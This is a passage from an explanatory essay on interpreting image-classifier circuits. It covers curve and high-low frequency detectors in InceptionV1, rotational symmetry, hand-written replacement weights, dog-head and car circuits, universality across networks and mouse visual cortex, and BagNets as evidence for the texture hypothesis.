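For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the output. The team calls this a conservative measure and attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. Splitting up the activation gives this explanation some support, because it often pointed to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team suggests that the neuron is better than people at spotting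 such curves. However, splitting up the activation shows only which neurons in layer 3a contributed, and many of those are curve neurons themselves. If one of them fires by mistake on a patch of grass, the result will look like a faint curve in the grass. The 55% is therefore good evidence that the neuron mainly responds to curves, but a good deal of its output may still be unexplained.

### Testing the neurons with drawings

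Photographs aren't labelled with the curvature of the lines in them, so the team drew curves of varying orientation and curvature, a standard method in research on animal vision. Some drawings raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changing the colour or fill made little difference.

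A tight arc contains more orientations than a shallow one, and a full circle contains all of them. A neuron that responds to one orientation of curve should therefore tolerate more rotation when the arc is tight. The team also used the drawings to test this, and the curve neurons behaved as predicted.

The neurons are sensitive to the bend of a curve as well as to its edges. They respond weakly to straight edges, which one can think of as arcs with an infinite radius, within a narrow range of orientations. To check whether any shape with an edge at the right angle would produce the same response, the team tested the neurons with corners made of two straight lines. A corner excited a neuron when one of its sides lined up with part of the neuron's curve, and most strongly when the whole corner came closest to the curve's shape. The team then rounded the corner in steps, and the strongest response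 increased with each step.

However, some barely visible changes to the drawings moved the activation by several standard deviations. Describing the neuron as responding to arcs near one orientation doesn't account for these jumps, because that description implies a smooth rise and fall. The team found similar jumps in edge neurons as early as the second layer and suspects that small changes to real images could exploit them even more. A written procedure that ignores the jumps may match the network on nearly every photograph but fail on an image designed to fool the network.

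To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them. As each photograph turned, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. The ten neurons cover the orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two different curves fill part of the gaps, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found more curve features spread across several neurons.

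### From edges to curves

The weights show how the neurons produce the responses seen in these experiments. Neurons in the first layer respond to small edges and stripes at particular orientations, much like the edge neuron with nine weights in the first section. The next layers combine these into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and small curves. Layer 3b combines the lines and small curves from layer 3a into the full curves.

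At each step, a neuron for a larger shape has positive weights from neurons for smaller shapes, placed so that the small shapes follow the tangent of the large one. The tangent is the straight line that just touches a curve at a given point, and it gives the curve's direction there. An arch, for instance, is made of a piece that slopes upwards on the left, a level piece at the top and a piece that slopes downwards on the right.

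An early curve neuron connects to a full curve neuron through 25 weights, one for each position in a five-by-five window. If the two neurons have the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. If they have opposing orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. If the orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc that fits the early neuron better. Someone who knew only what the two neurons respond to could have predicted these patterns, which is close to what Olah asks of a theory that explains weights.

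An invented detector with three positions along its arc shows how this works. At each position $i$, $m_i$ is the output of an early curve neuron with the matching orientation and $o_i$ the output of one with the opposing orientation. The matching neuron has weight +2, the opposing one has weight −1, and the bias is −3:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\; -3 + \sum_{i=1}^{3}(2m_i - o_i)\Big)$$

If every early neuron outputs 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, the results are:

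| Image | Weighted sum | After adding the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve, all three positions | +6 | 3 | 3 |
| Matching curve, two positions | +4 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching fragment, one position | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Opposing curve, all three positions | −3 | −6 | 0 |

The detector does not respond to a single fragment, responds weakly to an incomplete curve and responds strongly to a complete one. Cammarata found the same order in the photographs. An opposing curve gives the lowest value, as opposing curves did for 3b:379.

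The negative weights correct for errors in the early curve neurons. In layer 3a, these neurons also respond a little to curves rotated 180 degrees from the ones they detect, which the team calls echoes. Without echoes, the bias alone would keep the output at zero for an opposing curve. Suppose that a high-contrast opposing curve makes the opposing early neurons output 2, and that the matching ones echo it at 0.6 times that strength. Without the negative weights, the sum would be 3 × 2 × 0.6 − 3 = 0.6, and the detector would fire for the wrong curve. With them, the sum is 3 × (1.2 − 2) − 3 = −5.4, and the output is zero. The full curve neurons in layer 3b have no echoes. The negative weights are a plausible reason, although the toy detector isn't proof that the real one works this way.

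The circuit may also explain why colour matters so little. Some early neurons respond to a change from one side to the other between a particular pair of colours. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces their connections to the line neurons. A neuron for horizontal lines has positive weights from the neurons for colour changes between top and bottom, whatever the colours, and negative weights from those for changes between left and right. It can therefore respond to a red and green boundary as well as to a blue and yellow one. Curve neurons that take input from such line neurons can do the same.

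The next layer uses the curve neurons to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This independently supports the description of them as curve detectors, because a neuron that detected clocks would be an unlikely input to a spiral detector. By layer 4a, the distinction between detecting shapes and detecting objects becomes less clear. One neuron there appears to detect upward-facing curves but also responds to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explains the additional responses.

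The connection passes through a small intermediate step with its own ReLU, and the team calculated the grids of 25 weights by multiplying the two sets of weights together as if that ReLU weren't there. The same shortcut is misleading for the neurons at boundaries between fine and coarse detail, but for the curve detectors its results match how the neurons behave. Olah and colleagues also say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They see no sign of a second cause of firing among them, though there could still be a rare or weak one.

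The curve neurons respond a little more strongly when short lines cross the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and the tangent rule doesn't explain why. This response may help the network detect spoked wheels, clock faces with marks around the rim, or fur. It may also be a by-product of how earlier neurons tell a single line from a repeating pattern. The team doesn't choose between these explanations. The same response appears in networks trained on scenes instead of objects, so it isn't an accident of one training run.

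### Rotated copies of one circuit

A person would not want to read the weights of ten curve neurons if they could read those of one and rotate them. To a good approximation, they can. The ten neurons are rotated copies of the same detector, and their weights rotate with them. Researchers call this symmetry equivariance, and Olah and colleagues take its definition from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry:

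$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is an image patch, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten activations and $g$ is a rotation. Rotating the patch and then computing the activations (left side) must give the same result as computing the activations and then moving each one along the list (right side). If the ten neurons were exactly 36 degrees apart, rotating a patch by 36 degrees would change its activations from (5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

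For the weights, the corresponding rule is

$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where $T$ replaces each neuron with its rotated copy. The connection between two neurons then depends only on the angle between them, apart from a rotation of the grid itself. Suppose that ten early curve neurons connect to ten full ones. There are 100 pairs with 25 weights each, so 2,500 weights in total. With perfect symmetry there are only ten different angles between an early neuron and a full one, so 250 numbers determine everything.

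Early layers contain several such families. Line neurons come in rotated copies that cover only half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down. Some colour neurons come in copies for different hues, and others vary in both hue and orientation, which further reduces the number of independent parameters. Circle neurons come in different sizes, usually in different layers. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead published, Olah says the curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters and that this symmetry can reduce the count by a factor of up to 50. If that factor applied to the whole circuit, about 1,000 independent parameters would remain. A list of that many numbers is still much longer than a set of rules for tic-tac-toe, but a patient person could check it.

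The symmetry is only approximate, however. A square grid of weights fits exactly onto itself after a quarter turn but not after 36 degrees, so most rotated copies can't be exact. Olah and colleagues acknowledge picking four neurons that were 90 degrees apart and had clean weights to show the pattern between early and full curves. They also warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception. Someone who checks one copy and assumes the rest match would miss that difference, which could matter in an audit.

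To check whether they were reading too much into InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues trained a new network on ImageNet with rotational symmetry built in. Half of its neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond in the same way at every rotation. In the layer that corresponds to 3b, the network learned families for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and the direction of fur, all of which InceptionV1 also has. They count this as a successful prediction, which is fair because the design didn't specify what the neurons should detect. They describe the network's accuracy as abysmal, since they made no effort to tune it, so the result doesn't show that a network with built-in symmetry would work as well as an ordinary one. They have also seen curve neurons in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but in *Zoom In* they call their evidence across networks anecdotal.

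### Writing the weights by hand

The team now had a description of the neurons, a rule for the weights and a symmetry that reduced the work. Olah could try his own most demanding test on the curve circuit, which was to write its weights by hand.

In his talk, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up to the curve detectors. He avoided looking at InceptionV1's weights while writing the program. The symmetry makes such a program practical, because the program can define one template for a line or a curve and rotate it to produce the others.

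*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-built neurons with the original ones on drawn curves. Their activations approximate those of the original neurons across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the tangent rule is enough to detect curves, especially since errors in the early layers would have spread to the later ones.

The artificial circuit matches the natural one less closely outside the drawings. It works in greyscale and handles colour and texture less well. A greyscale detector can't find the boundary between a red shape and a green background of the same brightness, whereas InceptionV1 has colour neurons that feed its line neurons in such cases. The team had already described these colour neurons and their connections, so the gap partly reflects what Olah left out of the program, not only what the theory lacked. But the program can't test the parts of the theory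 it leaves out.

Agreement on drawings also doesn't show that the rest of InceptionV1 could use the artificial neurons. The team tested this in a preliminary experiment by replacing the natural circuit with the artificial one and measuring how well the network classified photographs. According to Christiano's *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, setting the curve neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and the handwritten replacement recovered half of that loss.

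The 3.3% loss alone shows that the network relies on its curve neurons to name objects. A perfect replacement would recover all of that loss, and the artificial circuit recovered around 1.65%.

### Christiano's case for finishing the job

Christiano considers this experiment the most exciting part of the team's work. He thinks a successful replacement would be much stronger evidence than anything else known about neural networks, but he doesn't think this one has succeeded yet.

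One of his concerns is the small sample. He doubts that the whole effect is noise, but its true size could be quite different. As an invented example, suppose the test used 1,000 photographs. The 3.3% loss would be 33 photographs, and recovering half of it would be a gain of 16 or 17. Suppose also that the replacement changed the outcome for 50 photographs. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about seven. A gain of 16 would then probably be real, but the true recovery could easily be a quarter or three quarters of the loss.

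The recovery of only half of the loss is also consistent with Christiano's objection that even a crude substitute could repair much of the damage from silencing neurons. Silence is not unusual for a curve neuron, since 3b:379 outputs zero in 89% of cases, but in normal use the later layers never receive zeros from all the curve neurons on a photograph full of wheels. A useful comparison would be a deliberately crude replacement, such as one that fires for any strong edge at roughly the right angle. The experiment would be weak evidence that the tangent rule is correct if this replacement also recovered half of the loss, and much stronger evidence if it recovered only a tenth.

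Christiano's main complaint is that the team stopped too early. They did not put much effort into the experiment and listed obvious improvements themselves, such as adding colour. He would recommend that someone new to the field first "finish the job" on curve detectors, then do the same for another neuron of similar complexity. His own test has looser rules that would make the work easier, since it allows any efficient code and lets people look at the original.

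Christiano would also accept a replacement for a single orientation instead of the whole family, which would be easier to write but harder to test. If the ten neurons contributed equally and independently to the loss, one of them would account for about a third of a percent. That is about 165 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which a careful test could still detect. Christiano agrees that the smaller effect is harder to confirm but expects it to be manageable. He worries that the work would be difficult and that too few people would appreciate it.

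Later research has done more to describe the curve features than to extend this test. Gorton checked the additional curve features with the same kind of drawings but did not build a replacement. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the whole family as a single object. It fits blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on together, to the activations in InceptionV1. One block was active for curves of every orientation, encoded their angle, and could reconstruct the full circle of orientations. This suggests the replacement could instead be a program that computes one angle and its strength, then derives the ten activations from them. It also changes what counts as a missing orientation, because the layer may still represent an orientation that falls in the gap between two neurons.

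Other work supports the idea behind the circuit but doesn't test the circuit itself. Doshi (2025) fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks to detect contours and found that they could link separate edges into a whole contour much as people do. Previous explanations of this ability relied on connections within a layer or back to earlier layers. These networks had neither, so a chain of layers that runs in one direction, as in InceptionV1, is enough for the task. A patent, *Curvature selective convolution filters for visual processing*, describes a network designed to detect curves, with a layer of neurons for different orientations followed by layers for curved segments and nearly straight contours. This order resembles the one in InceptionV1, but it isn't evidence of what networks learn in training, because an engineer chose it.

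Christiano still worries that curve detection may be one of the easiest circuits in the network, and that replacing even one neuron picked at random could be far harder. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article from the same project, gives him some support. It describes curve neurons as a natural thing for a vision system to have, since biologists had already found them in animals and it is easy to imagine how edges could combine into curves. By contrast, nobody on the team had expected the fifteen neurons in layer 3a that detect boundaries between fine and coarse detail. Olah and colleagues believe that all their methods, including handwritten weights, would work for those neurons too, with some adjustments.

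Both kinds of neuron are close to the input pixels, so a researcher can draw test images for them in a few lines of code. Drawing a dog's head from every angle takes a three-dimensional model and much more work. For neurons that detect such complex objects, Olah and colleagues expect to rely more on reading the weights, which they say remains easy even when drawing test images becomes hard.

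## Are detectors for dogs and cars built in the same readable way?

About a hundred of ImageNet's labels are kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to dog heads or parts of them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace some of these neurons through four layers to one that responds to a dog's head whichever way the dog faces. If people can read this circuit's weights as they read those of the curve neurons, readable circuits aren't limited to simple shapes in the early layers.

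### Two pathways to a dog's head

For three layers, the circuit handles left-facing and right-facing dogs separately. Each neuron for a left-facing part has a counterpart for the same part facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at every step, so evidence for a left-facing head counts as evidence against a right-facing one. Both pathways then excite a neuron that responds to heads facing either way. Olah's team calls this pattern "unioning over cases".

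The weights also depend on position. Some neurons respond to a head with a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, which lets the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs end up at the same point.

Olah and colleagues show in their article on equivariance that the weights from the neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads are mirror images. Such mirrored pairs are common in the middle layers, where rotated families like the curve neurons become rarer. This makes sense for a network trained on photographs, where dogs face left about as often as right but are seldom upside down. Another mirrored pair responds to a person beside an animal. Neurons that detect people excite each member of the pair on one side and inhibit it on the other, and neurons that detect dogs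 do the reverse.

The network could have detected dogs facing either way by a much cruder method, using a neuron that adds up eyes, fur and snouts anywhere in its window. Researchers who think networks recognise objects mainly by texture would expect something closer to this.

An invented example shows the difference. Let $L$ be 1 if there is a snout to the left of the eyes and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be the same for the right. The two pathways compute $\ell$ and $r$, and the final neuron adds them:

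$$\ell = \max(0,\, L - R), \qquad r = \max(0,\, R - L), \qquad h = \ell + r$$

The cruder neuron just counts snouts, so its output is $c = L + R$.

| Picture | $L$ | $R$ | Two pathways, $h$ | Counting snouts, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snouts on both sides of the eyes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No snout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons give the same output for every ordinary dog and differ only on the impossible one, so photographs of ordinary dogs can't show which method a network uses. The function $h$ is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Olah's team says the real circuit has some XOR-like properties.

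As with the boundary neurons, multiplying the weights through both layers would be misleading. A snout on the left has a weight of +1 through one pathway and −1 through the other, so it would seem to have no effect on the head detector.

### Wheels below windows

A neuron in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars. Car windows excite it at the top of its receptive field, and wheels excite it at the bottom, as in Olah's example of a connection between wheel and car neurons.

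*Visualizing Weights* describes a way to see this arrangement at a glance. At each position, the neuron has one weight for every neuron in the previous layer. The method combines those neurons in proportion to their weights and synthesises an image that excites the combination. For the car neuron, the resulting grid of images broadly shows car windows above wheels. The method produces only one image per position, so it can miss cases where several unrelated things excite the neuron at the same position.

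Someone who knew only that the neuron detects cars could have predicted the signs of some weights:

| Input | Weights at the top | Weights at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel neuron | Zero or negative | Positive |
| Car-window neuron | Positive | Zero or negative |

These predictions are much looser than those for curves. The tangent rule was specific enough for Olah to turn it into a program that writes weights. But "wheels below windows" doesn't specify how large the wheels should be, how far apart they should be, or what should happen when the car faces the camera and its wheels barely show. Buses also have windows above wheels, so the same pattern of signs would fit a neuron that detects road vehicles in general.

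It is also less certain that the car circuit's inputs are named correctly. A person can check the edges that the curve circuit starts from against the pixels, but the car circuit starts from "wheel" and "window" neurons several layers up. If the wheel neuron also responds to plates and clocks, the explanation of the car neuron contains the same error.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a neuron of its own.

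### What editing the weights would show

For both circuits, researchers looked at the largest weights and then explained them. The explanation for dog heads is also incomplete. Olah's team mentions in a note that parts of the head influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways too, bypassing the left-facing and right-facing neurons.

How much this matters depends on the strength of those pathways. Suppose that in the invented example each snout also excites the final neuron directly with a weight of $d$:

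$$h = |L - R| + d\,(L + R)$$

An ordinary dog now gives $1 + d$ and the dog with two snouts gives $2d$. If $d$ is 0.2, these are 1.2 and 0.4, so the neuron still responds much more strongly to a real head. If $d$ is 1, both are 2, and the neuron responds equally to both. The two mirrored pathways exist in either case, but they explain what the neuron responds to only if $d$ is small. *Zoom In* does not estimate $d$.

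A researcher could settle this by setting the negative weights between the two pathways to zero and showing the network ordinary and scrambled heads. In the example, the response to ordinary dogs would stay the same, while the response to two snouts would rise from $2d$ to $2 + 2d$. If the real detector's response to scrambled heads hardly changed, the inhibition between the pathways would matter less than the circuit diagram suggests.

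Olah's team planned a later article that would analyse the dog-head circuit in depth and test their theory by editing its weights. Distill, the online journal that hosted the project, lists nine articles in the series, but none is that study. They cover topics such as early vision, curves, symmetry, high-low frequency detectors and the layout of whole layers.

Some later work does intervene on higher-level features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits the activations of a vision transformer into features and treats each one as a hypothesis to test by controlled experiment. Changing a feature can show what the rest of the network uses it for, but not how earlier layers compute it, which is what the account of the dog-head circuit is meant to explain.

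The dog and car circuits have better support than a name based only on the photographs that activate a neuron most, because the weights also fit the name. They have much less support than the curve circuit, which the team tested with drawings and partly rebuilt.

### A detector that nobody expected

People already know what dogs and cars look like, so they may read familiar arrangements into the weights. This is less of a concern for the neurons in layer 3a that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail, because they surprised the team. The team calls them high-low frequency detectors. Spatial frequency is how rapidly a pattern changes from one place to the next, so feathers have a high frequency and a blurred lawn has a low one.

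According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, one of these neurons responds strongly to photographs of a hummingbird's head feathers and a microphone's lattice, each against a blurred background. It also fires where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so a change in detail is enough to excite it, even within a single object.

To test the neurons, the team drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

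There were at least two ways the network could have built them. It could have combined earlier detectors that already had a direction, as the curve neurons do, or it could have arranged inputs without a direction on opposite sides of the window. The weights favour the second way. The strongest inputs fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures, and every neuron in the family uses the same two groups. The neurons differ only in where the weights are positive and where they are negative. Let $F$ be the total from the fine group and $C$ the total from the coarse group. A simplified detector for fine detail on the left is

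$$a = \max\big(0,\; F_{\text{left}} - F_{\text{right}} + C_{\text{right}} - C_{\text{left}}\big)$$

If feathers on the left make $F_{\text{left}}$ equal to 1, a blurred lawn on the right makes $C_{\text{right}}$ equal to 1, and the other two terms are 0, the output is 2. The mirror image gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Feathers everywhere also give 0, because the two $F$ terms cancel.

The team checked the two groups with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns. It returned one combination of neurons for each group. On drawn textures, one combination responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and both mostly ignored orientation. One input, an earlier neuron that already detects contrasts in texture, does not fit this account neatly. The team would have expected its weights to form a positive stripe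 along the boundary, but the detector uses it like another neuron for fine texture.

In the next layer, these detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons with the strongest connections to them, eight detect boundaries. A neuron for vertical boundaries gets positive weights from both the detector for fine detail on the left and the detector for fine detail on the right, so this too is a union over two mirrored cases. Negative weights suppress a neuron when there is a boundary where the object should continue. Olah's team hopes that such recurring patterns, which they call motifs, will let people understand many circuits after working out a few.

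### Do other networks contain the same features?

If every new network learned different features, people would have to study each one from scratch. Olah's team therefore proposed universality, the openly speculative claim that similar features and circuits form across networks and tasks.

They also set a demanding standard of proof. One would have to show that several networks contain the same features over several layers, and that similar weights connect them. Finding two neurons in different networks that fire on the same photographs isn't enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would do that too. By this standard, the team had only anecdotal evidence. Besides the curve neurons, they had seen high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and a couple of low-level features in networks trained on scenes. They didn't offer such a comparison for dog heads or cars.

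The evidence for high-low frequency detectors later became somewhat stronger. The team found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. When they factorised the weights in AlexNet, an InceptionV3 and a ResNet, they again found one fine and one coarse group with opposite signs on the two sides. The circuits therefore match as well as the neurons, although this comparison covers only one step, close to the pixels.

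Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for shared features in three newer vision transformers that had learned from different tasks. One, called simply ViT, had learned to predict ImageNet labels. SigLIP had learned to match images with text, and DINOv2 had learned from images without labels. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Their version has one encoder $E_i$ and one dictionary $D_j$ for each network, but all three share the same list of 6,144 features:

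$$\hat{A}_j = E_i(A_i)\, D_j$$

The encoder turns one network's activations $A_i$ into feature strengths, and a second network's dictionary turns these into an estimate $\hat{A}_j$ of the second network's activations on the same image. Training rewards good estimates for all three networks at once. The estimates from one network to another were better than guessing each network's average activation, so the networks share information about the images.

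More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three networks. Features can fire equally often on different things, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a feature fired in all three networks on the same patch of an image. For roughly the top hundred features by contribution to the estimates, this happened 50 to 80% of the time. Across all features, the figures were 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DINOv2. The shared features include curves, dogs' faces without the eyes, and the open jaws of animals. Some features were specific to DINOv2, such as lines converging in the distance and the tilt of a scene.

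Because the method is designed to find shared features, Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder on each network to check whether the same features appeared without joint training. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, meaning that their directions were less than 60 degrees apart. Of the shared features, 38% matched a feature learned from ViT alone, 26% matched one from DINOv2 and 23% matched one from SigLIP, while random directions had no matches. They conclude that joint training finds real features that separate training misses, but the low overlap could also mean that joint training creates some features as a compromise between the networks. The features that fired together most often had more matches, so they are the best candidates for universal features.

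The study also reports that features that frequently fire together contribute more to the estimates, with a correlation of 0.89 among those that did so at least 1,000 times. This is probably partly automatic, because the measure of contribution depends on a feature's average activation. A feature that fires on many patches has more chances to raise that average and to fire when the other networks do.

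These results support universality for features and extend it to objects and their parts. But Thasarathan's team examined only the final layer of each network and didn't trace the weights that produce the features. Two networks could both have a feature for dogs' faces but compute it differently, one through left and right pathways and the other by counting snouts.

### Similar cells in mice

*Zoom In* suggested an even harder test, in which researchers first find an unfamiliar feature in artificial networks and then look for it in animals. Finding it there would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told Olah's team that high-low frequency detectors might be a good candidate.

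Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found neurons that resemble them. The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response and used these to synthesise 20 images per neuron. The images were made as different from each other as possible, while each kept a predicted response of at least 85% of that for the best image. The next day, they showed the images to the same neurons.

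Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. They responded to almost any piece of a certain texture in one part but needed a fixed pattern in the other. To check this, the team built images with a fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of texture in the other. These images produced 86% of the response to the original synthetic images, compared with 31% for texture across the whole field. In about three quarters of neurons, the textured part was tuned to finer detail than the fixed part.

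Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors. In a press release from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, contrasts the cells with classic ones that respond to edges in brightness. He says differences in texture or spatial frequency are the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

The team used the model to search for effective images without assuming what the neurons detect, so they are less likely to have found the two-part structure because they expected it. The match with InceptionV1 is only partial, though, because its detectors combine general fine texture on one side with general coarse texture on the other, while the mouse neurons need a particular pattern on one side.

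The evidence that the mouse neurons detect boundaries is also less direct than the evidence for their two parts. Ding and colleagues filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with different stripes, and 99% of neurons preferred images that contained a boundary. For 39%, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency. But these responses came from the model, not from recordings of mice, and the model is itself a convolutional network that may have added tendencies of its own. The study covers only mice, so it's unclear whether monkeys or humans have such cells.

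Even if the responses matched perfectly, the brain might build the detector differently. Ding and colleagues began to test this with a dataset that combines recordings from one mouse with an electron-microscope map of its connections. They scored how much each neuron's preferred images varied. A score of 0 is typical of a simulated simple cell, which needs an edge in an exact position, and 1 is typical of a simulated complex cell, which tolerates small shifts. Receiving neurons scored an average of 0.16 higher than the neurons that sent them signals, compared with 0.14 for pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting. This fits the idea that neurons combine narrow detectors into more tolerant ones, as in the last step of the dog-head circuit. But the difference between connected and unconnected pairs is small and comes from only 19 sending neurons. The team expects more complete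 maps to let them test how several inputs together produce the two parts of a cell.

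## Do networks recognise objects by their parts or by local texture?

InceptionV1 has neurons that combine parts into a dog's head, but it might name most dogs correctly without them. Fur covers most of a dog, and a small patch of it is often enough to rule out trucks and teapots. According to a rival account, image networks mostly collect such local evidence and make little use of how the pieces are arranged. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call one version of this account the texture hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, and contrast it with the shape hypothesis, which says that networks assemble edges into parts and parts into objects. If the texture hypothesis is right, the dog-head circuit could exist and be understandable to humans, yet explain few of the network's answers.

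### A classifier that adds up patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts at all. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. Brendel and Bethge shrank most of its three-by-three windows to a single position, so that no neuron receives input from more than a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores each square patch separately for every label and averages the scores:

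$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c\cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $N$ patches, $f(x_p)$ is a list of 2,048 features that the network computes from it, and $w_c$ holds the weights for label $c$. Take an image with only three patches and two possible labels, with invented scores:

| Patch | Dog | Elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's eye | 6 | 1 |
| Brown fur | 4 | 0 |
| Grey tree bark | −1 | 5 |
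| Average | 3 | 2 |

Softmax turns the averages into probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the answer is "dog". Swapping the positions of the patches does not change the answer. If more grey bark replaces the fur, the averages become 1.3 and 3.7 and the answer becomes "elephant", even though the eye is still there. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

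This crude method works far better than one might expect. The table shows how often the correct label was among the five best guesses on ImageNet, as measured by Geirhos and colleagues:

| Network | Width of the patches in pixels | Correct label in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9% |

BagNet-17 matches AlexNet's accuracy using 17-by-17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the image. BagNets trail ResNet-50 by more when only the first guess counts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports first-guess accuracy of 61% for BagNet-33 and 76% for ResNet-50.

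The averaging step of a BagNet is a human-understandable algorithm because it can be described in one sentence and anyone can trace a wrong answer to the patches that caused it. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. The networks also mistook typewriter keys for handheld computers. Counting the patches that favour a label works nearly as well as adding up their scores. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, top-five accuracy fell by only three or four points at the best thresholds.

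The patch scores are still opaque. A deep network turns the 3,267 colour values in a 33 by 33 patch into 1,000 scores, and explaining how it does this is the same problem as explaining InceptionV1, but on a smaller image. The facts about balloons and dog breeds that Lillicrap and Kording expect to resist compression are all in this part of the network.

### What similar errors can show

BagNets achieve high accuracy on ImageNet using only local patches, so high accuracy is not evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts. It is also not evidence that a network only adds up scores from separate patches, since a network that uses arrangement could be just as accurate.

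Similar errors are only slightly more informative. BagNet-33 and ordinary networks did badly on much the same ImageNet classes, but a class can be hard for any method, for instance because two breeds look almost identical. Error consistency is a stricter measure that compares individual images and corrects for luck. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, compute it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

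$$\kappa = \frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

In this formula, $o$ is the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently will agree in this sense on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. But if a tenth of the photographs are too blurred for any method to classify, two networks that work in entirely different ways could fail on exactly those photographs and reach a $\kappa$ of 1.

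A better test changes the image in a way that separates the procedures. In a BagNet, the effect of blanking out one region doesn't depend on what is in other, distant regions. If $x_A$ is the image with region $A$ blanked out, $x_B$ the same for region $B$, and $x_{AB}$ the image with both blanked out, then

$$\ell(x)-\ell(x_{AB}) = \big[\ell(x)-\ell(x_A)\big] + \big[\ell(x)-\ell(x_B)\big]$$

A detector that responds only when eyes and a snout are both present breaks this rule. If it outputs 3 when both are present and 0 otherwise, blanking out either one lowers the output by 3. Blanking out both also lowers it by 3, rather than by 6, the sum of the two separate effects.

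Brendel and Bethge ran this test on ordinary networks by blanking out a quarter of each image, patch by patch and then all at once. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, followed the rule closely for regions more than about 30 pixels apart. It also kept most of its accuracy (79.4%, down from 90.1%) on images scrambled into textures, which people found very hard to recognise. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, broke the rule more often, so patch-adding describes them less well than VGG-16, for which it is a fair first description. They did not include InceptionV1 in the comparison.

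### A cat with elephant skin

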